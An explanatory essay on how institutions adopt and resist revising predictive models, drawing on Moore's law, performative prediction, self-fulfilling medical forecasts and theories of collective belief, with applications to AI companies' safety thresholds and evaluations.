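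Meyer and Rowan reached these conclusions by argument and example. They suggested experiments, such as testing whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include economic projections, but did not run them. Lynne Zucker published an experiment on a related idea the same year. Meyer and Rowan also said their account applies less where customers can easily judge what they are buying, because a company there depends more on doing the work well. Their account should therefore fit AI safety policies better than computer chips, since outsiders can test a chip much more easily than they can tell whether a policy has prevented a disaster.

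Organisations can also create the rules that others must follow. Meyer and Rowan mention car manufacturers, which try to influence both public opinion about what makes a car desirable and the legal standards for a satisfactory one. Rivals then have to compete under rules that an established company helped to write.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a California company that made some of the first integrated circuits, or chips. He published a short article in the trade magazine *Electronics* about how many components manufacturers would put on one chip. Adding components spreads the chip's cost over more of them but also makes a defect more likely, so at any time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for that to change for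 at least another ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He had only a handful of data points, going back to 1959.

The forecast held up well. In 1975 Moore, who had co-founded Intel in 1968, told a conference of engineers that the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. Some of the earlier growth had come from designers using the space on a chip more efficiently, and little of that space was left to save. Over ten years, the slower rate reduces the expected growth from a factor of 1,024 to 32. Moore was using his law descriptively, so he changed the rate when he expected growth to slow.

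In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), the historian Christophe Lécuyer argues that Moore designed his law as a tool for managing innovation, selling Fairchild's and then Intel's chips, and beating other companies. This differs from the account people often give, in which the industry later turned Moore's observation into a target. Moore's 1965 article is consistent with Lécuyer's argument, since Fairchild's customers could read in it that chips were about to become much cheaper.

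Intel could not keep up with Moore's law on its own, because it relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. A company that makes the machines for printing circuits on silicon needs years to develop a new one. If the machine is late, customers cannot make their next chips, and if it is early, nobody will buy it yet. According to Lécuyer, this is why Moore and his closest associates promoted the law so heavily and set up industry roadmaps to fix the direction and pace of work. A manager at an equipment company who doubted that the industry would meet a date would still have good reason to plan for it.

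American semiconductor companies drew up the first national roadmap in 1992, through their trade association. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the roadmap became international. It came to include long tables of "technology requirements", giving the dimensions and tolerances that manufacturers would need in each future year. The engineers who compiled the tables coloured a cell red if no one knew how to meet the requirement. Researchers used the red cells to decide what to work on, whereas in a pure forecast those cells would have been a reason to expect slower progress.

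Companies also tried to beat the dates. In the 1994 edition, chips with features of 180 nanometres (billionths of a metre) were due in 2001. Companies moved so fast that the 1997 edition changed the date to 1999. Each company could assume that its competitors had read the same table, so a company that only met the date might finish behind a competitor.

The last edition of the international roadmap, published in 2016, forecast that transistors would stop shrinking in the usual way by about 2021. Only four companies were still making the most advanced chips, down from about two dozen in the early 2000s, so there was less need for a public timetable to coordinate them. Engineers replaced the roadmap with a broader one that was not built around Moore's law. Manufacturers have since continued to fit more transistors on each chip, but at greater expense.

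Moore came to call his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies believed they would fall behind competitors if they didn't keep up with the curve, so they spent whatever it took to do so. Others think something like Moore's law was bound to happen. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extends the curve back through vacuum tubes to the mechanical calculators of 1900, whose makers could not have been following Moore's forecast. Lécuyer puts less weight on belief or inevitability and more on people at Intel who promoted the law and gained from it. He credits their handling of the law and the roadmaps with helping Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

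Intel was as committed to its forecast for processor speed as it was to Moore's law, and planned just as well, but it could not make the speed forecast come true. Around 2000 it expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz, or 10 billion cycles per second, within about a decade. In 2004 it cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor, largely because faster chips ran too hot. Moore's law lasted because transistors could keep shrinking. But nothing in physics requires a new generation of chips every two years, so the view that Moore's law was inevitable does not explain why the industry kept such a regular schedule.

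Lécuyer's explanation of the schedule is the most convincing, at least for the roadmaps. It works less well for Japanese and South Korean memory manufacturers, which kept up even though they had no wish to help Intel. The fear of falling behind that Moore described explains their behaviour better. The two accounts are compatible, because Intel could use Moore's law to direct other companies only if those companies had their own reasons to follow it.

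Intel itself eventually fell behind the pace of Moore's law. In 2015 its chief executive admitted that new generations of chips were taking about two and a half years, and the next generation, which the company called 10 nanometres, arrived about three years late. When Intel announced in July 2020 that its 7-nanometre process was also behind schedule, its shares fell 16% in a day, and its chief engineering officer left soon afterwards. Investors were reacting to a missed date and to rivals' progress more than to Moore's law. Still, falling behind now had consequences for the company, whereas Moore had only had to correct a forecast when he announced a slower pace in 1975.

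By this time the names of the generations no longer described the chips' physical dimensions, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect. In the early 1990s, a generation's name gave the approximate size of the smallest features on the chip. Manufacturers kept reducing the number with each generation after it had stopped matching any particular measurement. In 2021 Intel renamed an improved version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7". The company had a reasonable case for the new name, since the process packed in about as many transistors as its competitors' 7-nanometre chips.

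## How adopting a model changes the evidence for it

Chip manufacturers spent heavily to keep up with Moore's law, so its accuracy is partly a result of their spending. When a model changes what it describes or predicts, sociologists and philosophers call the effect performativity. Before an institution adopts a model, an accurate forecast is usually evidence for the model's hypotheses, because the forecast would probably have missed if they were badly wrong. After adoption, people act on the forecast, so it may come true even if the hypotheses are false, or fail even if they are right.

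### Banks and options

The sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* gives the standard example. A rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank cannot turn its loans into cash fast enough, and it fails. Merton warned that the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. But the failure is not evidence that the bank had made bad loans, because a sound bank would also have failed in the same run.

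The size of the effect depends on who makes the prediction. Van Basshuysen points out in *Performative Power in Science* that a stranger who predicts a bank failure changes nothing, whereas a famous economist who predicts one might start a run. He calls this ability to influence outcomes performative power, and says it depends on how many people hear a prediction, whether they believe it, and whether it matters to them. He would measure it by how far the outcome moves from what it would have been without the prediction. An institution that writes a model into its rules gives the model a great deal of this power, because staff have to act on its predictions.

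Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, distinguished three levels of performativity in his book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). It is "generic" if people in a market merely use a piece of economics, and "effective" if using it makes some difference. It is "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if the difference makes the market more like the theory. MacKenzie also allowed for the reverse, in which using a theory makes it less accurate.

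His main case was a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published it in 1973, the year an options exchange opened in Chicago. Prices often differed from the formula at first. Traders then began to carry sheets of prices calculated from it, buying options that looked cheap by the formula and selling those that looked expensive, which pushed prices towards it. *Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) contrasts this with the theory of nuclear fission, which changed the world by making bombs possible but did not change how atoms split. Traders' use of the formula was not the only influence on how well it fitted, because trading also became cheaper over the same years, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic. After the stock market crash of October 1987, prices moved away from the formula again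 and stayed away.

### A forecast that moves its own target

Statisticians normally assume that the data will be the same whichever model they choose. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. If a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, for instance, the bank charges more interest, which makes the applicant more likely to default. A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data it brings about:

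PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a single case, including its outcome, ℓ is the size of the error, and E means the average. Since θ appears in both places, a new model changes the outcomes as well as the forecasts.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have made smaller errors on the data that this one brought about. Anyone who retrains a stable model on its own results gets the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining is sure to reach a single stable model if

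ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit, γ is the minimum upward curvature of the error measure around its lowest point, and β is the maximum rate at which the error measure's slope can change. If ε is larger than γ/β, which roughly means that people react too strongly to small changes in the model, retraining may never settle. In a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their finances to improve their scores, retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could change little, and diverged when they could change a lot.

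Suppose a trade body forecasts each year how many factories will install a new machine. With no forecast, the average would be 10. But firms are afraid of falling behind, so the actual average is 10 plus half the published forecast. The trade body first forecasts 10, based on past records, and an average of 15 factories install the machine. It forecasts 15 the next year and the average rises to 17.5, then it forecasts 17.5 and the average rises to 18.75. The forecast's distance from 20 halves each time. A forecast of 20 is right on average, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20, even though the average would have been 10 without a forecast.

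For squared error on a single number, γ/β is 1, and ε is 0.5 in this example, so the condition holds. If each forecast installation led to 1.2 real ones, successive forecasts would be 10, 22, 36.4 and so on, growing without limit.

A trade body that forecasts 20 and observes 20 cannot tell from this match which of the following situations it is in:

| Average with no forecast | Effect of publishing a forecast | Average when the forecast is 20 |
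|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adds half the forecast | 20 |
| 20 | None | 20 |
| 30 | Subtracts half the forecast | 20 |

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that businesses would react to any authoritative public forecast and so make it false. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered in 1954 that a forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe their argument in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, the outcomes form an unbroken line from the left edge to the right. That line must meet the diagonal, where the forecast and the outcome are equal.

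That helped forecasters, but it doesn't help anyone test the hypotheses behind a forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data these models produce give no reason to change them. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain why it is hard to do better than a stable model. An institution can check that a model is stable using that model's own data, but to check that it is optimal, the institution would need to know what would happen under every alternative.

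The model with the smallest errors may even exaggerate. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event has a 70% chance if the forecast is 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 percentage points. A forecast of 75% is exactly right, with an average squared error of 0.1875. If the forecast is 83%, the event happens only about 77% of the time, yet the average squared error is lower, at about 0.183. The higher forecast moves the chance further from 50%, which makes the event easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, to distinguish it from learning about the world as it is.

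### Accurate forecasts and bad decisions

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that calibrated forecasts can be found efficiently however people react to them. He also showed that such forecasts can be useless. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. If a forecaster switches at random between 50% and slightly more, the event happens half the time. The calibration can be made as close to perfect as desired, but the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error is 0.25. Always forecasting zero would have made the event happen only 1% of the time, with an average squared error of 0.01. Nobody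 would meet this exact situation in practice, but it shows that calibration after adoption does not by itself prove that a model is good.

In medicine, an accurate model can do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and stops treating patients with poor prospects, those with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

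The hospital might not notice, as some invented figures show. Suppose that with treatment, 80% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours survive six months, and that the hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. Without treatment, survival among patients with fast tumours falls to 30%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because the gap between the groups has grown from 30 points to 50. Its calibration is worse, because it predicted 50% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 30% survived. But if statisticians retrain it, it will predict 30% for these patients, be calibrated again, and still keep them below the cut-off.

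Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, without retraining, it has made no difference to patients. Either doctors treat everyone as they did before, or they have changed treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect. A useful model should therefore become less well calibrated once doctors use it. The proofs cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. The supporting evidence comes from simulations, not patient data, so the paper shows that this harm can occur under ordinary conditions but not how often it does.

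### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can look mistaken because it led people to take precautions that prevented the harm. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. The better the help works, the more of these predictions turn out wrong. In this case the districts want the effect, and nobody is gaming a measure.

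A company's safeguards on an AI model also weaken the evidence about whether the model is dangerous. For example, a dangerous model might have an 80% chance of leading to a serious attack within a year if released without safeguards and a 4% chance with them, while a harmless model would lead to none. If someone starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, a year without attacks should raise their confidence that the model is harmless from 50% to 83% if there were no safeguards, but only to 51% if there were. Critics who cite the absence of attacks as proof that the threshold was too cautious are therefore relying on very weak evidence, as are supporters who cite it as proof that the safeguards worked.

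An institution that ignores the effect of its predictions on outcomes may keep reversing them. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast. In the case of warnings, this would mean that an institution predicts harm, takes precautions and sees no harm. It then updates its model to predict no harm and drops the precautions, and the harm occurs. Its predictions alternate forever, even though each update is a reasonable response to the latest data.

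The opposite danger is that a bad model becomes impossible to criticise. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many models predicted exponential growth in cases, but actual growth was often linear. Ortmann reports that researchers attributed much of the overestimate to people changing their behaviour after hearing the predictions. This may well be right, but as he says, a modeller could defend any failed forecast this way, and the defence is hard to check without knowing what people would otherwise have done.

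People notice some of these errors more readily than others. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well in the past because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to send them home, many would have become seriously ill, and someone would have noticed. A false prediction of high risk can be harder to detect. If an employment office denies training to people it expects to stay unemployed, many will stay unemployed, and officials may conclude that nothing could have helped them. Swiss records suggest this conclusion would be wrong, since workers at high risk stood to benefit most from the most effective training but were less likely to get it.

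### Data that could tell the cases apart

All these problems arise because nobody observes what would have happened without the model. The most direct remedy is a holdout, in which an institution withholds the forecast, or the action based on it, from some randomly chosen cases. In the factory example, the held-out cases would average 10, 20 or 30, showing which row of the table was true. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They note that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mostly on predictive performance, which would miss the harm in the radiotherapy example.

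Holdouts work badly for a public forecast. Nobody can keep news of a bank's expected failure from half its depositors, and firms in a holdout would hear the trade body's figure from their rivals. If the model guides separate offices or hospitals, they can adopt it at different times, preferably in random order. Analysts can then compare adopters with places still waiting, which is better than comparing one place before and after adoption, because other policies and trends may have changed in the meantime. Where a whole country adopts a model at once, van Basshuysen suggests building a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of similar places that did not adopt it.

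Records from before adoption give a baseline, but they reflect the practices of the time, as the pneumonia patients with asthma show. Old forecasts are also worth keeping. When the trade body forecast 10 and then 15, the outcomes were 15 and 17.5. If nothing else had changed, these two years would be enough to show that each extra unit of forecast added half a unit to the outcome, and that the outcome with no forecast would have been 10. Once the forecast settles at 20, new data no longer contain this information.

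No responsible company would remove the safeguards from a dangerous AI model to create a holdout. But a company could test the model's abilities in a sealed environment and record the attacks its safeguards block. If many capable people are trying and failing to misuse the model, the warning that it was dangerous was probably justified. If nobody is trying, that is some evidence against the warning, though the safeguards may also discourage people from trying.

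Zezulka and Genin propose that forecasters predict what would happen under each available decision. A safety team, for example, would estimate the harm both with and without safeguards. In any given case, the team can check only the estimate for the decision it made, so the other still depends on trials or assumptions. But staff who read both would not mistake a low estimate that assumes safeguards for a reason to remove them.

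### Whether modellers may aim for an effect

If forecasts change behaviour, a modeller could choose one for the behaviour it will produce. In 2021 van Basshuysen and three colleagues argued that pandemic models deserved some credit for encouraging people to keep their distance, even where their predictions were poor. They compared the modeller to a doctor who warns a patient about unhealthy habits. The doctor isn't incompetent if the patient changes them and lives. However, they thought people should consider such effects only when judging a model afterwards, not when building or choosing one.

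Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied in 2022 that performativity "is never a legitimate purpose for a model". Distancing has harms as well as benefits, and reasonable people disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the harms. A scientist who publishes an unlikely worst case to frighten people into staying at home has settled that question for them while appearing only to report facts. Winsberg and Harvard want scientists to say what will happen under each course of action and let the public choose.

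Ortmann thinks that modellers cannot always avoid influencing what they model. His example is the claim that climate change is a "tragedy of the commons", in which every country gains by continuing to pollute whatever the others do. If governments believe this and stop cooperating, their belief may be making the model true. Scientists can keep using the model, say nothing, or switch to a more hopeful one that fits the evidence equally well, and each choice will affect what governments do. He concludes that in such cases scientists may consider the consequences when choosing, even without the consent of those affected.

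Ortmann's argument shows that scientists sometimes have to choose between effects, but not that they are entitled to conceal how they chose. He says there is often no room to explain the choice, for instance in a summary for policymakers, but one sentence would usually be enough. He also accepts that openness removes most of the objection, as when a government asks economists to design an auction and everyone knows they are trying to shape the bidding.

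Van Basshuysen now thinks the problem is weak models that have great influence. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that countries with public debt above 90% of national income tended to have shrinking economies. Governments cited the figure to support spending cuts before a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, and two colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other flaws in 2013. Van Basshuysen's remedy is more competition between models, with journals, universities and the press sharing responsibility for it. This would help public debate, but an institution that has written one model into its rules has already ended that competition internally.

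Winsberg and Harvard have the stronger argument about secrecy, and there is another reason to accept their view. If a modeller secretly inflates a forecast to make people careful, colleagues who later compare it with events will be testing a number the modeller never believed, and they may then revise hypotheses that were right. A safety team can avoid this by publishing its honest estimate of the danger and stating separately how much extra caution it wants.

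## Why institutions resist revising a model they are committed to

An institution can keep a predictive model despite good evidence against it. In an AI company with a safety threshold, staff may feel that criticising the threshold would let colleagues down, or may never have thought to question it. Announcing that an AI model has crossed the threshold may delay a profitable release, and a company may not want to be the first to abandon a test that all its rivals use. Some of this resistance is useful, because a rule offers little protection if people drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

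### What members owe one another

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a group can believe something its members do not. *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, by Gilbert and Pilchman, illustrates this with small talk. Joe, wanting to be pleasant, says "Lovely day!" and Karen politely agrees. When they meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" This seems true of what she and Joe believe as a group, even if both privately dislike the weather.

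On Gilbert's account, people collectively believe a claim if they are jointly committed to believing it "as a body", meaning that together they speak and act as a single believer would. They make this commitment by openly showing that they are ready to make it, and a murmur of assent can be enough. Their motives don't matter, so one person may want the discussion to end and another may want to please the boss.

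If Jake decides on his own to go to the shop, he can change his mind, but if he and Sue have a joint commitment, neither can end it alone unless they had some understanding that allowed this. While it lasts, each owes it to the other to conform. If Jake contradicts a view they are jointly committed to, a stranger can say that he is mistaken, but Sue can also complain that he has let her down. Gilbert thinks this explains why people feel entitled to rebuke a colleague who denies what "we" have agreed. They would not have that right if most of them merely happened to hold the same opinion.

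The duty still leaves room for dissent. A member who speaks for the group must keep to its position, but can add that they personally doubt it. How much the commitment restricts behavior depends on the claim. A shared belief that smoking is bad gives members a reason not to smoke, while a shared belief in the big bang hardly affects what anyone does. Safety thresholds are more like the belief about smoking, since staff have to act on them. Members can also jointly commit themselves to whatever their leader says on some subject. They may then have obligations they don't know about, much like employees who agree to follow company policies without reading them.

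Gilbert argued in 2000 that joint commitments slow science. A scientist who begins to doubt the group's view may not pursue the doubt, and may ignore evidence that supports it, because contradicting the group risks a rebuke or even ostracism. Outsiders have fewer of these commitments, which would explain why they sometimes make changes that insiders don't. *Collective Belief, Kuhn, and the String Theory Community* (Weatherall and Gilbert, 2015) applies the idea to physicists working on string theory, a candidate for a fundamental theory of physics. Weatherall and Gilbert think it explains several features of that community well, but they take those features from one physicist's account, Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), which is highly critical of string theorists.

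### Whether commitments hold beliefs in place

*Community Beliefs and Scientific Change* (Andersen, 2017) gives a simpler explanation of why outsiders help. Scientists are trained to see problems in a certain way, so someone trained differently may see a solution that they miss. Andersen also thinks Gilbert's explanation is hard to test, because if a claim is in the textbooks and much other research relies on it, scientists will be reluctant to give it up whether or not they owe each other anything.

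Andersen accepts that pairs of people and research teams form collective beliefs, but thinks that whole scientific communities rarely do. One of the few good candidates comes from medicine. In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, proposed that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers. Earlier researchers had abandoned a similar hypothesis, too soon according to Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021). In 1994 the US National Institutes of Health held a conference to settle what doctors should do. Fourteen panelists, chosen for their expertise and neutrality, heard 22 researchers, deliberated in private and issued a statement. They probably didn't all agree with every part of it, but they let it stand as the panel's view, and Andersen thinks the wider community tacitly did the same.

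Even this commitment did little to discourage new evidence, because the statement described itself as a "snapshot in time". Andersen adds that scientists also have a norm of sharing evidence against accepted views. If that norm is also a joint commitment, a scientist who finds such evidence has to break one commitment or the other, and Gilbert's theory does not show that scientists will break the norm of sharing.

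According to Andersen, Gilbert replies that people form collective beliefs in ordinary conversation all the time, so scientists must form many as they discuss their work. Gilbert also suggests, and Andersen agrees, that a community's collective beliefs help explain why some personal beliefs become so entrenched. But Gilbert's reply shows only that these commitments are common, and they may still be too weak to hold back a science.

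Andersen's doubts apply less to a company than to a scientific community, because employees know that they work for the company, and the company adopts its safety policy in writing on a particular date. However, a company's board can usually change the policy without asking everyone, and Gilbert says that this kind of understanding can release people from a joint commitment. But the people who know about the contrary evidence often lack the authority to act on it. Andersen's point about conflicting norms suggests that it would help if the policy itself made reporting evidence against it a duty, so that an engineer who did so would be honoring a commitment to colleagues.

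*Paradigm Shifts and Group Belief Change* (2024) raises a different objection. It argues that the main constraint on how a group revises its beliefs is the weight of the evidence, not its members' commitments to each other. That seems right about what the group ought to believe, but it doesn't settle what members may do before the group has changed its view. If the evidence against a committee's model is overwhelming, the committee ought to drop it, but a member who announces the change in the committee's name before the others have agreed still wrongs them.

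The objection is stronger against using commitment to explain delay. Doctors had ordinary reasons to doubt Marshall and Warren. Many thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and it took years to show in trials that antibiotics stopped ulcers from coming back. Someone who attributes the delay to joint commitment would have to show that doctors changed their minds more slowly than this evidence justified.

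### Belief or acceptance

Critics whom Gilbert calls rejectionists agree that groups have the attitude she describes, but say it is acceptance, roughly in Cohen's sense, rather than belief. A group can choose to accept a view because it serves the group's goals, but nobody can simply decide to believe something.

Gilbert answers with the example of six strangers in a railway compartment. One says that it is far too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. They now have a collective belief, which makes them a group. Since the group did not exist beforehand, it cannot have decided to adopt the belief, as acceptance would require. In another example, Fran and her partner Trudy agree that they need to believe their future is bright. They don't believe it together until one of them says that their future is bright and the other agrees.

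The philosopher Raul Hakli objected that this extra step is easy, so a group can form a view at will. Gilbert and Pilchman reply that the couple might be interrupted or change their minds. They also doubt that the dispute is worth having in these terms, because philosophers developed both concepts by thinking about individuals, and groups may have states that match neither. Gilbert's earlier *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* also argues that "collective acceptance" is a better name for something else groups do.

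The compartment is a good counterexample to the rejectionists' claim that all such attitudes are acceptance. But acceptance describes safety policies better, because a company that already exists decides to adopt them, partly for reasons of cost and reputation. Employees' obligations to each other may be the same whether the company believes a claim or accepts it, but the proper reasons for revision differ. A company that merely accepts that an eight-hour hacking test marks danger can reasonably change the test because it takes too long to run, but the length is irrelevant if the company claims to believe that the test marks danger. A company that revises its policy should therefore say whether it has learned something about the danger or is changing its rule for convenience.

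### Silence and seniority

People may also be held to a commitment they never meant to make. In *Joint Commitment, Coercion and Freedom in Science*, Bouvier (2009) compares two groups of researchers. In one, the French sociologists Émile Durkheim and Marcel Mauss set out a research programme in a joint 1903 paper. Younger colleagues joined it by writing for Durkheim's journal, and in 1938 Mauss was still using "we" to present the group's work. Bouvier finds no evidence that anyone had to be pressured into this commitment.

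In September 1927, at a congress in Como, Niels Bohr presented his principle of complementarity, which was meant to make sense of quantum mechanics. Bouvier follows the historian Mara Beller, who thinks Bohr was trying to speak for the whole group of physicists around him in Copenhagen. Werner Heisenberg disagreed with the principle in private, but neither he nor Wolfgang Pauli objected in public, so other physicists took it to be the view of the Copenhagen school. A month later, in Brussels, Heisenberg and Max Born announced that "we" regarded quantum mechanics as a complete theory, with basic hypotheses "no longer susceptible of modification", and Bohr did not object.

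Bouvier thinks many apparent joint commitments in science are one-sided. The economist Ludwig von Mises held that human action is rational by definition. When his former student Fritz Machlup suggested changing what "rational" meant, Mises was indignant and shunned him for years. Machlup seems not to have known he was supposed to be committed to the principle until Mises reproached him for breaking it. There is no sign that Mises thought he owed Machlup the same loyalty. *Passive Consensus and Active Commitment in the Sciences* (2010) also casts doubt on whether a certain kind of implicit joint commitment is possible at all, because it is hard for everyone to know that everyone has made it.

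Gilbert holds that even an agreement made under pressure has some normative weight. Bouvier grants that people may feel bound by such an agreement but denies that this makes the pressure legitimate. His idea of one-sided commitments describes some workplaces better than Gilbert's theory does. In a joint commitment, a chief executive who ignores the safety policy wrongs the staff, and they can object. If only the staff are committed, they have to follow a doubtful model while their superiors feel free to make exceptions. The Copenhagen case also shows that managers shouldn't treat silence at a meeting as agreement.

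Experts sometimes deliberately present a united view. Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, studied scientists who had to decide on a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They had to weigh the authority a consensus would give them against the value of accurately reporting how far they disagreed. If experts hide a disagreement, their successors may not know which parts of the conclusion were in doubt and most need checking. Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, propose "deliberative acceptance", in which the group takes a joint position but reports the minority's dissent. They argue that a persistent minority which the others cannot dismiss improves the deliberation and so adds to the conclusion's authority.

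### When a figure comes from an office

In Gilbert's account, members of a group know what they have agreed to and can rebuke one another for breaking it. Sociologists who study institutions have found resistance that requires neither this knowledge nor rebukes. Much of the laboratory evidence relies on an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a completely dark room appears to move. *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* explains that this happens because nothing else is visible to locate the light by. People asked how far it has moved are uncertain, so other people's answers easily influence them.

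In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether a group's inflated estimates would persist as its members were replaced. They used the autokinetic illusion, in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. Collaborators of the experimenters said the light moved around 15 inches, while people judging alone said about 4. The experimenters then replaced the collaborators one by one with new volunteers, and later replaced those volunteers too. The inflated estimates lasted for four or five generations of volunteers after the last collaborator left, but drifted down towards the usual figure. *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness of prescribed norms* describes a later study of the same kind, in which the more arbitrary estimates faded sooner.

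Lynne Zucker's 1977 experiment tested whether people would hold on to such estimates longer if the estimates seemed more official. Each volunteer judged the light with a partner who secretly worked for Zucker and gave high estimates. Zucker told some volunteers only that the partner was another participant. She told others that they and the partner belonged to an organisation, and she told some of these that the partner held the position of "Light Operator". Someone else later gave quite different estimates. Volunteers who had learned the high figure from a Light Operator resisted the change most, and those who had learned it from an ordinary participant resisted least. None of the volunteers had a stake in the figure, and nobody punished them for changing it.

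*Institutional Theories of Organization* (Zucker, 1987), a review of the field, argues that penalties weaken an institution. If an organisation has to punish people for departing from a practice, they must be able to see an attractive alternative. The most entrenched practices need no enforcement because people don't see other ways of doing things. If so, a company may find it easier to revise a model's threshold when staff argue about it than when nobody mentions it.

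The experiment gives only limited support to this view. Zucker lists differences in information as a competing explanation for resistance to change. Volunteers may well have thought that a Light Operator knew more about the light, which would have made it sensible to trust the Operator's figure over a newcomer's. The light also never moved, so no volunteer could find out that the high figure was wrong. Engineers can sometimes test a threshold against events, but when a forecast concerns a disaster that has never happened, staff, like the volunteers, have little to go on except who gave them the number.

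### The price of a finding

An assessor who is ready to doubt the model may still hesitate to report a result that would be expensive. Suppose that missing a real crossing of a threshold costs 100, in whatever units the institution uses, and that declaring a crossing costs C, whether or not it is real. C might include delay, extra security and lost sales. If the assessor thinks the probability of a crossing is p, staying silent has an expected cost of 100p. It is therefore better to declare when

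100p > C, or p > C/100

The assessor should declare a crossing when its probability is above C%. Evidence that makes a crossing 30% likely is therefore enough if C is 5 but not if C is 60, even though the written threshold and the test results are the same. To get from 30% to 60%, the assessor would need new evidence that was 3.5 times as likely if the crossing was real as if it was not.

Wanting strong evidence before reporting a crossing makes sense if the safeguards really cost 60 and a missed crossing really costs 100. The danger is that readers will see "no crossing" in the report and conclude that the AI model lacks the ability, when the assessor thought there was a 30% chance that it had it. A company that strengthens its safeguards may also see its assessors report fewer crossings, and may wrongly conclude that its models have become safer.

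An assessor who considers only the company's interests will set the standard too high if other people bear most of the damage. Suppose a missed crossing costs the public 80 and the company 20. The assessor will declare a crossing only when its probability, p, is above C/20, where C is the cost of declaring. With C at 5, the required probability is 25%, but it would be 5% if the assessor counted the full loss of 100. With C at 60, the assessor will never declare a crossing, because missing even a certain one would cost the company only 20.

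People may look for flaws in a test and rerun it only when they dislike the result. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20% of the time, and that repeated tests are independent. A company that allows itself up to three attempts and stops at the first pass will clear the model 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). This can happen without anyone falsifying anything, and each request to repeat a test may sound reasonable. Deciding beforehand how many tests to run and how to combine their results prevents it.

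### Waiting for someone else to move

Some institutions keep a model because others use it. Zucker gives the example of a college that wants to replace grades with written comments. Its students will suffer unless graduate and professional schools agree to admit them based on comments. The college may therefore keep grades even if it is quite sure that comments are better.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) whether companies could get stuck with an old standard when all of them would prefer a new one. If the companies want the same thing and know it, they don't get stuck, because one can switch knowing the rest will follow. But if they are unsure of each other's preferences, each may wait for another to start, which Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia.

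Suppose two companies use the same safety test. Sharing it is worth 10 to each, because customers and regulators can compare their results. Sharing a better test would be worth 12 to each, but a company that uses either test alone gets only 4. If one company switches, both gain 2 if the other follows, but the first loses 6 if it doesn't. Switching first is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the other will follow is above 75%, the point at which the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.75 × 2 = 0.25 × 6). If each company puts that chance at 70%, neither will switch, although both want the new test. A company that hopes its rival will go first has even more reason to wait.

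In this example, the companies could solve the problem by talking. Each could say it would switch if the other did, and neither would have a reason to lie. Farrell and Saloner found that communication removes the inertia when both companies want to change but can worsen it when they disagree. A company that prefers the old test can say it won't follow, which may stop a change that would have benefited the two companies overall.

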